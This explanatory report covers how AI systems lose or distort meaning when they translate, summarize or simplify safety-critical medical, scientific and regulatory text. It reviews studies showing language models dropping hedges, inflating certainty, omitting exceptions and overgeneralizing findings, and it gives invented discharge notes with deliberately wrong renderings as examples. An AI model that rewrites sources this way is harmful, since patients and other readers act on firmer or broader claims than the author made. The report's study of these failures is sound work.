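# Signaling information loss when AI systems translate or compress safety-critical text

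## What translation and summarizing can lose, and what it means to flag it

Hospitals, law firms, public agencies and private users now ask AI systems to translate, summarize or simplify documents that someone will act on, such as discharge instructions, radiology reports, contracts and emergency warnings. The original document is the source text, and the system's version is the output. A fluent output can still lack a word or clause that the reader needed, and its fluency makes the gap hard to notice. Signaling information loss means alerting someone that this may have happened.

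Here is an invented note for a patient who is leaving hospital:

> Your dizziness may come from the new tablets. You must keep taking them until the clinic calls, unless your pulse falls below 50. You must not take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours.

A summary might run:

> Your dizziness comes from the new tablets. Keep taking them until the clinic calls, up to 4 a day.

And a German translation might run:

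> Ihr Schwindel kommt möglicherweise von den neuen Tabletten. Sie sollten sie weiter einnehmen, bis die Klinik anruft, es sei denn, Ihr Puls fällt unter 50. Sie müssen nicht mehr als 4 Tabletten in 24 Stunden einnehmen.

In English, the German amounts to: "Your dizziness possibly comes from the new tablets. You should keep taking them until the clinic calls, unless your pulse falls below 50. You do not have to take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours."

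Both versions read well, but a patient with a pulse of 45 who has only the summary would not know to stop taking the tablets. That patient might also take 4 tablets at 11 p.m. and 4 more after midnight, because the summary gives the limit per day rather than per 24 hours. A patient who has only the German translation would not know that they shouldn't take a fifth tablet.

### Doubt, duty and the words they share

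The word "may" in the note expresses doubt, and "must" expresses a duty. Linguists treat both as modality, the part of meaning that deals with possibility and necessity. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* describes epistemic modality as concerning what is possible or necessary given the available evidence ("this may be pneumonia"), and deontic modality as concerning what a law or other set of rules requires, allows or forbids ("the operator must stop the pump"). A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly", that limits how firmly a writer makes a claim.

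*Introduction to Semantics* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, 2020) notes that "must" and "may" can each express either what is required or allowed (deontic use) or how certain something is (epistemic use). On a hospital ward, "the patient may eat tonight" probably means that the patient is allowed to eat, while "the patient may vomit tonight" is a forecast, and a reader can tell the two uses apart only by knowing how hospitals work.

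The semanticist Angelika Kratzer has an influential account of how one word can have both an epistemic and a deontic reading. On her view, "may" means that something holds in at least one of a set of possible situations, and "must" means that it holds in all of them. The context supplies the set. If the set contains every situation that fits the evidence, the reading is epistemic. For the deontic reading, Kratzer starts from the situations that could develop out of the actual facts and ranks them by how well they satisfy the rules. The ranking matters because rules also cover what happens after somebody breaks one. For example, a driver who has double-parked must pay a fine, although nobody would pay it if everyone always obeyed the rules. An English paraphrase can keep an ambiguous "may", but a translator working into a language with separate words for permission and possibility has to choose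 between them.

Negation makes this worse. "He may not have any cake" means that he isn't allowed any, but "he may not be home" means that he is possibly out. English "must not" means "required not to", while the similar-looking German "muss nicht" means "not required to", because the "not" applies to the action in English and to the obligation in German. The error in the German note above comes from confusing the two. *Modality and Language* calls the combination of modals with negation "a fountain of idiosyncratic facts", most of which have no systematic explanation, so there is unlikely to be a simple rule that a translation system could follow.

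### Who and what a statement covers

Scope qualifiers and exceptions limit a claim or rule. A scope qualifier, such as "in adults over 65" or "for the first two weeks", specifies which people, period or quantity the claim or rule covers. An exception, usually introduced by "unless" or "except", excludes cases the rule would otherwise cover. Both are easy to mistake for minor details because they don't express uncertainty or obligation.

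*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a medical abstract that OpenAI's GPT-4 simplified. The original reported that both "acute" (single-session) and "chronic" (repeated) arm-cranking exercise improved the function of the main artery of the arm more when combined with electrical stimulation of the lower limbs. In the simplified version, the exercise improved "arm function". Trienes and colleagues call the loss of the two time frames a deletion and the change from the artery to the arm an oversimplification. Across 104 simplified abstracts, their annotators recorded 1,000 losses, about three quarters of which were oversimplifications that left a vaguer version of the information in the text.

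Writers can express doubt without a hedge such as "may." *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds uncertain statements in journal articles, including those that give a study's limitations or warn that its conclusions do not generalize. "The trial enrolled only men" is a statement of this kind. The software also records whether the uncertainty is the researchers' own or comes from an earlier study, a distinction that a rewriter can lose. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024), a study of whether summaries preserve the doubts in news articles and blog posts, includes the sample sentence "He believes that the Earth is flat." A summary that drops "He believes that" keeps the rest of the wording but presents one person's belief as fact.

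### Omission, strengthening, weakening, substitution

An output can change the meaning of its source text in four ways. Omission leaves content out, as happened to the pulse exception in the summary of the hospital note. Strengthening makes a claim more certain or a rule stricter, as when "may come from" becomes "comes from". Weakening does the opposite, as in the German note, where "must" became "should" and "must not" became "do not have to". Changing "must" to "should" affects meaning as well as tone, because one can sensibly tell a friend "you ought to call your mother, but of course you don't have to", while "you must call your mother, but of course you don't have to" makes no sense. Substitution replaces content with something different, such as "24 hours" with "a day".

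This report calls a change in how certain a claim sounds "certainty distortion", following *From 'May' to 'Is'* by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026). They imagine scoring the certainty each text expresses from 0 to 1, then subtracting the source text's score from the output's. A positive result is inflation, and a negative one is deflation. In their opening example, a real radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. A language model's paraphrase dropped "possibly" and left the disease as the explanation. Such shifts are common, affecting up to 75% of outputs in their tests.

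These changes also differ in whether the source text entails the result, meaning that the result must be true if the source is. The source normally entails a weakened statement. For example, a diagnosis that is certain is also possible, and if a rule forbids a fifth tablet, nobody has to take one. The weakened statement is still true but less useful, sometimes dangerously so. The source does not entail a strengthened statement. Omission can have either effect. Omitting a whole independent sentence leaves the rest true, but omitting an exception, a scope qualifier or a hedge strengthens the text by leaving a broader or firmer statement than the writer made. The number of missing words is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

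A critical item is a piece of the source text whose loss could change what the reader does, so what counts as critical depends on the document. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's instructions to professional translators, is the most concrete attempt to define critical errors in translation. Under these instructions, translating twenty kilometers as twenty miles is a critical error, but translating zero Celsius as 32 Fahrenheit is fine because the temperature is the same. Translating "possibly" as "with certainty" is also critical, in the same category as losing a "not". But dropping "strongly" from "I would strongly recommend throwing this product in your garbage" is not a critical error. That seems right for a product review but wrong for a clinical guideline, where "strong" is often a formal grade of recommendation.

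Specia also gives the example of a sentence that says it is safe to walk around Mexico City alone late at night. A translation that repeats this bad advice contains no error, because the risk was already in the source. Faithfulness is the degree to which an output carries the meaning of its source, whether or not the source is true. If a service manual omits a step, a faithful translation omits it too.

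### What a summary may leave out

In a translation, omission is almost always an error. The draft error list in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, which translation professionals use to grade work, puts omission under accuracy, beside addition and mistranslation. The list requires a target text to reflect its source, "allowing for any differences authorized by specifications". For example, if a client wants a manual for British cars adapted to American ones, the translator is supposed to swap left and right.

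A summary is supposed to leave out much of its source, so "loss" here means only that the summary omitted an item its reader needed or changed an item it kept. Simplification falls somewhere between translation and summarizing. Trienes and colleagues call it "inherently lossy", even when professional editors do it, because the plain version has to be easier to read and still reasonably short.

Careful people disagree about what a reader needs, so no fixed list of things a summary must keep will suit every reader. Trienes and colleagues asked annotators to imagine a patient who would benefit from understanding the trial, and to mark the losses that would matter to that patient. Two annotators worked on each abstract. Their agreement on which sentences of the original had lost something was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on the exact words was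 much lower, at 0.17 on a measure of overlap that also runs up to 1. The annotators were trained linguistics students with experience of medical texts, so the disagreement probably reflects the task more than the people.

Although a summary may omit claims, it may not strengthen the ones it keeps. A summary of that radiology report could reasonably leave out the lung disease, but if it mentions the disease, it has to keep the "possibly".

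### The writer's doubt and the model's doubt

The "possibly" in the radiology report expresses the radiologist's uncertainty, so the output should convey it at the same strength. The system translating the report can also be uncertain, for example about whether it has picked the right word for an abbreviation. The system should flag this uncertainty about its own output, because the radiologist never expressed it.

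A writer's uncertainty about a claim and a model's uncertainty about how to translate it vary independently. The model's confidence in its translation can be high when a diagnosis is tentative and low when an order is firm. Belem and colleagues therefore distinguish the certainty a statement expresses from whether the statement is true, and from calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

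People confuse the writer's doubt with the model's, and the research vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to train models to hedge when they are unsure, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses "faithful uncertainty" for the same goal. In both, "faithful" means that the wording matches the model's own confidence. Researchers estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers conflict. On the usual score, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

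Hedging to show the model's own uncertainty would do harm in a translation, though it is sensible in a system that answers questions. Suppose the source text reads "the patient has a fracture" and the model is unsure of the word for "fracture". If it writes "the patient may have a fracture", the reader will attribute the model's doubt to the doctor and might ask for another X-ray. The reverse mistake is to turn "may have a fracture" into "has a fracture" because the sentence was easy to translate.

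This problem also arises with human interpreters in court. Course material from the Open University describes research in which hedges and words like "well" made a witness seem uncertain, so an interpreter who added or deleted them could change how credible the witness appeared. *Specialised Experts in Court* (2026), a study of 50 Mandarin–English interpreters in simulated Australian hearings, treats the accurate rendering of hedges as central to procedural fairness.

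Medical interpreters have a workable way to flag problems in their own interpreting. The US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) requires them to render everything "without adding, omitting, or substituting" and to be open about their own difficulties. NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) suggests that an interpreter who needs something clarified tell everyone present "I, the interpreter, did not understand" and then ask the speaker to explain. NCIHC's newer draft guidance, *Prompts and Examples*, has interpreters convey the speaker's uncertainty, along with sadness, humor and irony, and make clear when they speak for themselves. An interpreter's "I" ordinarily means the patient or the doctor. Saying "The interpreter made a mistake" deliberately breaks that convention, so nobody in the room can take it for the doctor's remark.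 A machine's flag needs some similar way to show that it comes from the machine and not from the original speaker or writer.

### What a flag is, and who can use it

A flag is any sign to the reader that a particular output, or part of it, may have lost meaning. It might be a warning sentence or a word left in the source language. It can report a doubt about one verb or a known gap, such as two exceptions that a summary leaves out. A general notice under every translation that machines make mistakes is not a flag, because it is the same whether the output is perfect or dangerous. Flags are meant to support appropriate reliance, which means using an output when it is good enough and not using it when it isn't. Accepting a bad output is called over-reliance.

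Omissions are awkward to flag. When Trienes and colleagues record a loss, they can always point to a passage in the original, but they can point to a place in the simplified text only if something vague remains there. A complete deletion leaves no words to mark. Readers may not ask about the missing information either, since someone who never saw the words "acute and chronic" has no particular reason to wonder about them.

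A flag can go to three kinds of people, who can do very different things with it. The author, such as the doctor who wrote the discharge instructions, knows what the source text should mean and can reword a sentence that translates badly, but often cannot read the translation. A professional intermediary, such as a bilingual nurse or a translator who corrects machine output, may be able to read both versions and repair the output. The third is the final reader, who acts on the translation.

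The final reader usually has the most at stake and the least ability to check the output. NCIHC uses the term limited English proficiency for people whose English does not let them deal effectively with health care providers and social services. These readers need a translation because they can't rely on the English original. Even when the original is in a patient's own language, technical vocabulary can make it hard to check, as with a summary of a trial abstract. A manager who asks for a summary of a contract could read the contract, but wants to avoid having to. Advice to compare the output with the original is therefore useful to a nurse but nearly useless to a patient, who can ask someone for help or, if the matter allows, delay acting.

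## How rewriting changes how certain a text sounds

The radiology paraphrase that omitted "possibly" comes from a test by Belem and colleagues. They had language models rewrite about 1,200 sentences from research articles and chest X-ray reports, then compared how certain the originals and rewrites sounded. Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

### Measuring a change in certainty

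If c(text) is a text's certainty score, the difference between an output and its source is

δ = c(output) − c(source text)

The distortion rate of a set of texts is the share of pairs in which certainty changed at all:

distortion rate = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of all pairs)

The inflation rate counts only the positive differences, and the deflation rate counts only the negative ones. None of these rates reflects the size of a change, so a slight strengthening counts as much as a shift from "could be" to "is".

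Nobody has a reliable way to calculate c. Belem and colleagues tried classifiers that score one sentence at a time, but the scores clustered near the top of the scale. One classifier could detect when a claim got weaker but hardly registered when one got stronger. It gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 after the verb was changed to "strongly support".

The researchers settled on comparing the two texts side by side. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4 mini, receives the source text and the output without labels, reasons about the wording of each, and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Such models can favor a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. They kept the milder answer when both runs favored the same text and counted the pair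 as unchanged when the runs contradicted each other, which happened in 7% to 18% of the science pairs, depending on the model and the task.

Belem and colleagues then showed 240 of the pairs to 129 people, who agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect). Because no single person's answers could serve as the standard, the researchers compared each person with the average of the others. The mean correlation with that average was 0.34 for a person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge can therefore reasonably stand in for one more human rater, though that is a modest standard when raters disagree this much.

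The judge may also flag changes in certainty that did not occur. In a pilot, an early version compared 100 science sentences with rewrites by other models told to keep the certainty the same. It flagged 13 of the rewrites, 9 as more certain and 4 as less certain. Some of those changes may have been real, but a distortion rate around 13% could be mostly noise.

### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

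The main test used 397 findings from research articles and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Models either paraphrased a research finding or rewrote it as a New York Times journalist would. They either paraphrased a radiology sentence or put it into simpler language. The percentages of outputs that changed the certainty of the source were:

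| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (OpenAI) | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

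Every model changed the strength of the finding in more than a third of its plain paraphrases of science text, though a plain paraphrase doesn't obviously call for such a change. News style raised the rate further, most of all for Claude Haiku 4.5. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept those words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 began with "Scientists have discovered".

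Four of the five models did better at simplifying radiology sentences than at paraphrasing them, which is odd because simplifying normally changes more. The prompts may be the reason, since only the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and not to omit medically important details.

On the science sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two models did both about equally often. On the radiology sentences, four models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 raised it only 0.6 times as often as it lowered it.

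Some of this could be mechanical, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become weaker and a very firm one can hardly become stronger. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain science sentences, but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the already firm sentences. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

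Larger models change how certain a text sounds somewhat less often, depending on the model family. On news rewriting, the rate of such changes fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. It fell from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models and was nearly the same for the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models (44.3% and 46.1%). On radiology paraphrases, the largest models still changed the certainty of 19% to 27% of sentences.

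Language models often make text sound more certain when they rewrite it, but this doesn't seem to be unavoidable, since two of the larger models more often did the opposite. The full-size GPT-5.4 weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them when rewriting in news style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the middle model of its family, weakened radiology sentences slightly more often than it strengthened them.

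Most of the changes are also slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge rated clearly different, the distortion rate in news style fell from 44–75% to between 4.3% and 15.6%, though four of the five models still inflated certainty more than they deflated it. The stricter rate probably better reflects how often a reader would be seriously misled, while the looser one reflects how often a rewrite changes the source's certainty at all. An older classifier also gave lower rates than the GPT judge, but under both measures science sentences changed more than radiology ones, and GPT-5.4 mini did better than its related models at news style. This agreement makes it less likely that the judge was simply favoring its own outputs.

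The dataset also includes a sentence that a human journalist published about each finding. The judge reported a change of certainty in 23.9% of those sentences, roughly a third to a half of the rate for the models. This was not a controlled comparison, so the difference may not mean that journalists are more careful. The journalists were writing real articles, perhaps with the whole paper and an editor's help, whereas each model had a single sentence and a one-line instruction. The selection of the data may also favor the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version readers had rated as a close match, which probably excluded some of the worst human distortions. Earlier research on press releases and news, which Belem and colleagues cite, suggests that people inflate about 30% of findings.

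Rates are lower for whole documents. The researchers also had the five smaller models rewrite the findings sections of 800 radiology reports and 500 abstracts from 2020, early enough that people almost certainly wrote them. The judge first matched each claim in the output with its counterpart in the source. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims in abstracts, and the models strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. In the radiology reports, certainty changed in 2% to 5% of sentences.

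A report has about six sentences, so if changes occur independently at 5% per sentence, roughly one report in four contains at least one. Nobody has yet checked this version of the judge against human raters, so these rates are less certain than the sentence-level ones.

### Small steps through repeated paraphrasing

Text often passes through several rewrites. A radiologist's report might become a paragraph in a discharge letter, and the letter might become a plain-language message to the patient. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output until there were five versions. They then compared every version with the original.

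The science sentences changed mostly in the first paraphrase and little after that, while the radiology sentences kept sounding more certain as paraphrasing continued. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the original, and after five, 40% did. The share that sounded less certain stayed flat, below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3. Once a radiology sentence sounded more certain than its source, later paraphrases seldom reversed the change, while sentences that had become less certain often ended up sounding more certain.

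In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present". Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might accept the first change and perhaps the second. Checking the last version against the original would show the whole shift.

It isn't clear why only the radiology sentences drifted. They contained 4.84 hedging words per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the science sentences, so the models had more hedging to remove at each step. But the two kinds of text differ in many other ways, and the researchers do not present the count as an explanation.

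### Claims that become broader

Rewriting can also broaden a claim without removing a hedge. "The drug lowered blood sugar in these teenagers over 26 weeks" and "the drug lowers blood sugar in teenagers" sound equally certain, but the second covers many more people and has no time limit. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten older models for this kind of change by comparing 4,900 summaries with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles that the models had summarized.

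They looked for three changes. A result about a particular or counted group could become a "generic", an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A past-tense result could move into the present tense, and a description could become a recommendation. In one abstract, two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which left out the doses and the period and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

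Peters and Chin-Yee compared how often each model's summaries and the original texts contained a broad conclusion. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in the summaries, depending on the model and the prompt. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from 1 point lower to 20 points higher. They therefore suggested using Claude for scientific summaries. That advice may not apply to other tasks or later versions, given how often Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of findings in the news-style test.

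They also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. This holds for ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but the evidence for a general trend is weak. With the simplest prompt on the same 100 medical abstracts, the gap was 30 points for the older GPT-4 Turbo, 26 for DeepSeek and 21 for ChatGPT-4.5.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarize new studies for clinicians. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, which is easy to misread, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, odds 4.85 times as high would mean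 that about 76% of the models' summaries did, a large difference but less than double.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the measurements but objects to the baselines. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious and compressed prose that scientists write, and Journal Watch is a narrow genre for clinicians. Grawitch argues that any summary that tries to explain what a result means will look like an error when compared with either. The discussion sections of ordinary papers generalize much more freely. Grawitch also tried the prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear, though, as Grawitch says, a trial on one article is only an anecdote.

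The objection is partly right. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true, and changing "reduced" to "reduces" is often harmless. But a summary for someone who will act on it should not extend the finding to patients the study left out without saying so. The objection also depends on readers knowing how to discount a generic, and lay readers seem less inclined to do so, so a summary that a cardiologist would read with the usual reservations can mislead a patient. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees rate one-sentence findings. The laypeople took generics to apply more widely, and found them more credible, than most of the scientists did.

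### Asking for accuracy, and turning down the randomness

Instructing a model not to introduce any inaccuracies may make it more likely to draw broad conclusions. When Peters and Chin-Yee tried this, the odds of a broad conclusion rose to 1.9 times those under a plain request. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.02 against a threshold of 0.025) and differed sharply between models. DeepSeek's gap grew from 26 to 67 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shrank from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they have not tested this.

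Belem and colleagues got better results by adding three instructions one after another. They told the models to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate (make things up), and finally to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for science paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news style. The first two instructions did not change the models' tendency to inflate certainty, but adding the third roughly balanced inflation and deflation.

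Even if the errors balance out on average, individual readers can still be misled, because about 40% of the rewrites misstated the certainty of their source. If half of a hospital's summaries were too firm and half too tentative, the errors would cancel out on average, but every patient would have an inaccurate summary. The instruction is still worth including because it takes almost no effort, but it can't replace comparing each output with its source.

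The two studies also disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. They recommend the lower setting, as does *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's news release about their work. Belem and colleagues found the reverse for certainty. Greedy decoding distorted it 9% to 20% more than a temperature of 1 did, mostly by inflating it.

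The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of error, so both results can be true. A simple example shows how the later result could arise. If a model gives "is" a 60% chance and "may be" a 40% chance at some point in a sentence, random sampling keeps the hedge four times in ten, and greedy decoding never keeps it. Someone who wants to preserve hedges has no good reason to rely on a low temperature.

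### Where the extra certainty comes from

The greedy decoding result rules out random sampling as the explanation for lost hedges. Belem and colleagues tested whether models instead strengthen claims they judge true and weaken those they judge false. They prompted the models to assess each science finding and compared the assessments with the changes. The correlation was about −0.1, close to zero, which is fairly strong evidence against this explanation.

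Compression explains part of the effect. A writer who has to shorten a sentence can delete "the evidence suggests that" and still have a sentence. Shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated, but news style still raised inflation after the researchers controlled for length. Even when news-style outputs were within one word of the source's length, several models strengthened the claim in 45% to 55% of them. So limiting how much a summary may shorten its source would not solve the problem.

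Genre conventions probably matter too. Science journalism favors firm verbs, and a model trained on a lot of it may write "researchers have discovered" regardless of the source's wording. This would explain why news style was worse than paraphrasing. It might also explain why radiology fared better, because radiologists have settled conventions for expressing doubt, and a model has no stock sentence about a particular patient's chest. But genre can't be the full explanation, since models also changed the certainty of science findings when only asked to paraphrase them.

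The third possible cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer answers that sound decisive and widely useful, the model will learn to produce them. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favored helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Belem and colleagues cite more specific evidence from question answering, where models began to favor emphatic wording only after this stage of training and people rated answers lower for expressing doubt.

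All of that evidence concerns models giving their own answers, which is a different task from rewriting someone else's text. A good test would give a model the same sentences before and after preference training, but Belem and colleagues did not run one. The only evidence from summarizing is thin. Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This would fit an effect of preference training if the finished models had received more of it.

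When Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues gave their survey to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both models rated generics as broader and more credible than even the laypeople did. The researchers had predicted that the laypeople would give the highest ratings. Models therefore don't seem to treat generics as weak statements, which makes it less likely that they replace careful claims with generics because they treat the two as equivalent.

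If models learn from what people publish, hedges lost from published text may also lead later models to hedge less. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers for testing summaries, compares abstracts from before and after the spread of language models. Hedging words fell by 22.8%, while assertive language stayed about the same. This is consistent with AI assistants removing hedges from drafts, though fashions in the field could also have changed. A later summary of an abstract can't restore hedges that were removed before publication.

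### Translation can keep the hedge and change its force

All of the tests so far were in English. Translation adds a problem that comparing words would not reveal, because speakers of different languages hedge to different degrees. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use firmer expressions. Such phrases are therefore weaker evidence of doubt when they come from a Japanese speaker.

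Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how expressions of certainty affect readers' reliance on AI answers in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...". The person then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences in personal caution can't explain any difference between the two languages.

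The participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the Japanese hedges were less effective as warnings. Participants also relied more on firm answers in Japanese. French and German hedges worked about as well as English ones, although participants relied less on firm expressions in German than in English.

A translation can match the original word for word and still sound more or less certain to its reader. If an English discharge note says "this may be an infection", a Japanese reader may take an accurate translation with an everyday hedge as close to a plain statement. An English reader of a literal translation from Japanese may instead mistake a polite formula for real doubt. A translator who knows both languages well might choose a stronger hedge in Japanese, which an automatic comparison could mistake for an error.

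The experiment supports this reasoning only indirectly. Participants judged replies to trivia questions, not translated documents. Each language had only five weak expressions, so a few unusual phrases could have changed the result. A patient with a fever may also read a hedge more carefully than someone answering a quiz about capital cities.

The same researchers also used examples to prompt models to hedge their own answers in each language. OpenAI's GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English answers. The extra hedging did not protect Japanese readers. Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded sure by how often people relied on sure-sounding answers, and got about 12% for Japanese and 7% for English. The finding suggests that models pick up the hedging habits of each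 language. It concerns a model's own doubts, so whether models adjust a writer's hedge when they translate it is a separate question.

Few studies directly test whether machine translation changes how certain a text sounds. Researchers have known for decades that modality is hard for translation software. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015) cites work on the difficulty from 1994. The closest modern test set is *ACES* (2022), which includes German sentences with modal verbs. In one example, the correct English translation says that a freedom "could end" and the incorrect one says that it "will end". The researchers created these errors by replacing or deleting the modal verb in Google Translate output, so the set can test whether automatic scoring detects such errors but not how often translation systems make them.

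The few tests of real systems are small. In the transcripts of two university seminars, for example, Google Translate and DeepL rendered most hedges and emphatic words accurately but dropped or mistranslated some. Belem and colleagues leave other languages to future work. Nobody seems to have measured how often current systems turn "may be" into "is" when they translate medical reports. The English rewriting rates are a poor substitute, because a translator, unlike a paraphraser, isn't told to find new wording.

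## Obligations, permissions and exceptions in legal and regulatory text

Legal and regulatory texts depend more on deontic words, and on the conditions and exceptions that limit each rule, than on hedges. Deontic words make an action compulsory, advisable or optional. Drafters often give these words fixed meanings that differ from everyday usage, so a rewrite in natural English can change the rule.

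### Verbs with fixed meanings

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) assign a verb to each kind of provision in their technical standards. Under the drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2004), "shall" states a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A recommended course of action is "preferred but not necessarily required".

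The ISO/IEC rules use "shall" for a standard's own requirements and reserve "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a national law. The 2021 edition has a separate section on "external constraint" (ISO/IEC, 2021). "The installer shall hold a license" therefore creates a requirement, while "The installer must hold a license" refers to one that exists outside the standard, and an installer in a country without such a law might ignore it.

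An ordinary paraphrase can go wrong with each of these verbs:

| Wording in the standard | Meaning under the drafting rules | Natural paraphrase | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | The standard requires it | must | The duty seems to come from an outside law |
| should | The standard recommends it | needs to | Advice sounds compulsory |
| may | The standard allows it | can | Permission becomes a statement about ability |
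| may not (later editions) | The standard allows leaving it undone | must not | Freedom not to act becomes a ban |

In the 2004 edition of its drafting rules, ISO/IEC told drafters not to use "may not" for a ban and to write "need not" when something was optional. A later revision replaced "need not" with "may not". Under that revision, "the supplier may not label the box" means that the supplier is free to leave the box unlabeled, though almost anyone unfamiliar with the rule would read it as a ban. A model that rewrites it as "the supplier must not label the box" follows ordinary English usage but turns an option into a ban.

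Publishers follow different conventions for words like "must". Internet standards follow RFC 2119, which defines MUST, SHOULD and MAY as levels of requirement. In an example from guidelines published by OASIS, a standards consortium, a lower-case "must" only describes an intended effect, while MUST states a requirement that a product has to meet. The same word can therefore mean different things in two technical documents, and the excerpt given to a summarizer may not show which convention applies.

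The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "should" in its guidance for something "suggested or recommended, but not required", as its *Small Entity Compliance Guide* for makers of dietary supplements explains. But that guide also restates a binding regulation in plain language, so it contains both rules and advice. If a summary changes one of the regulation's "musts" to "should", a manufacturer may treat a legal duty as optional. A company that reads "must" where FDA wrote "should" won't know that it can depart from the guidance if its alternative satisfies the law.

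In translation, the dictionary equivalent of a verb may not follow the target language's drafting conventions. The 2004 ISO/IEC rules, for example, forbid using "devrait", the most obvious translation of "should", to express a recommendation in French. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German body that represents workplace safety in standardization, point out that translators, too, have to follow the table of verbs.

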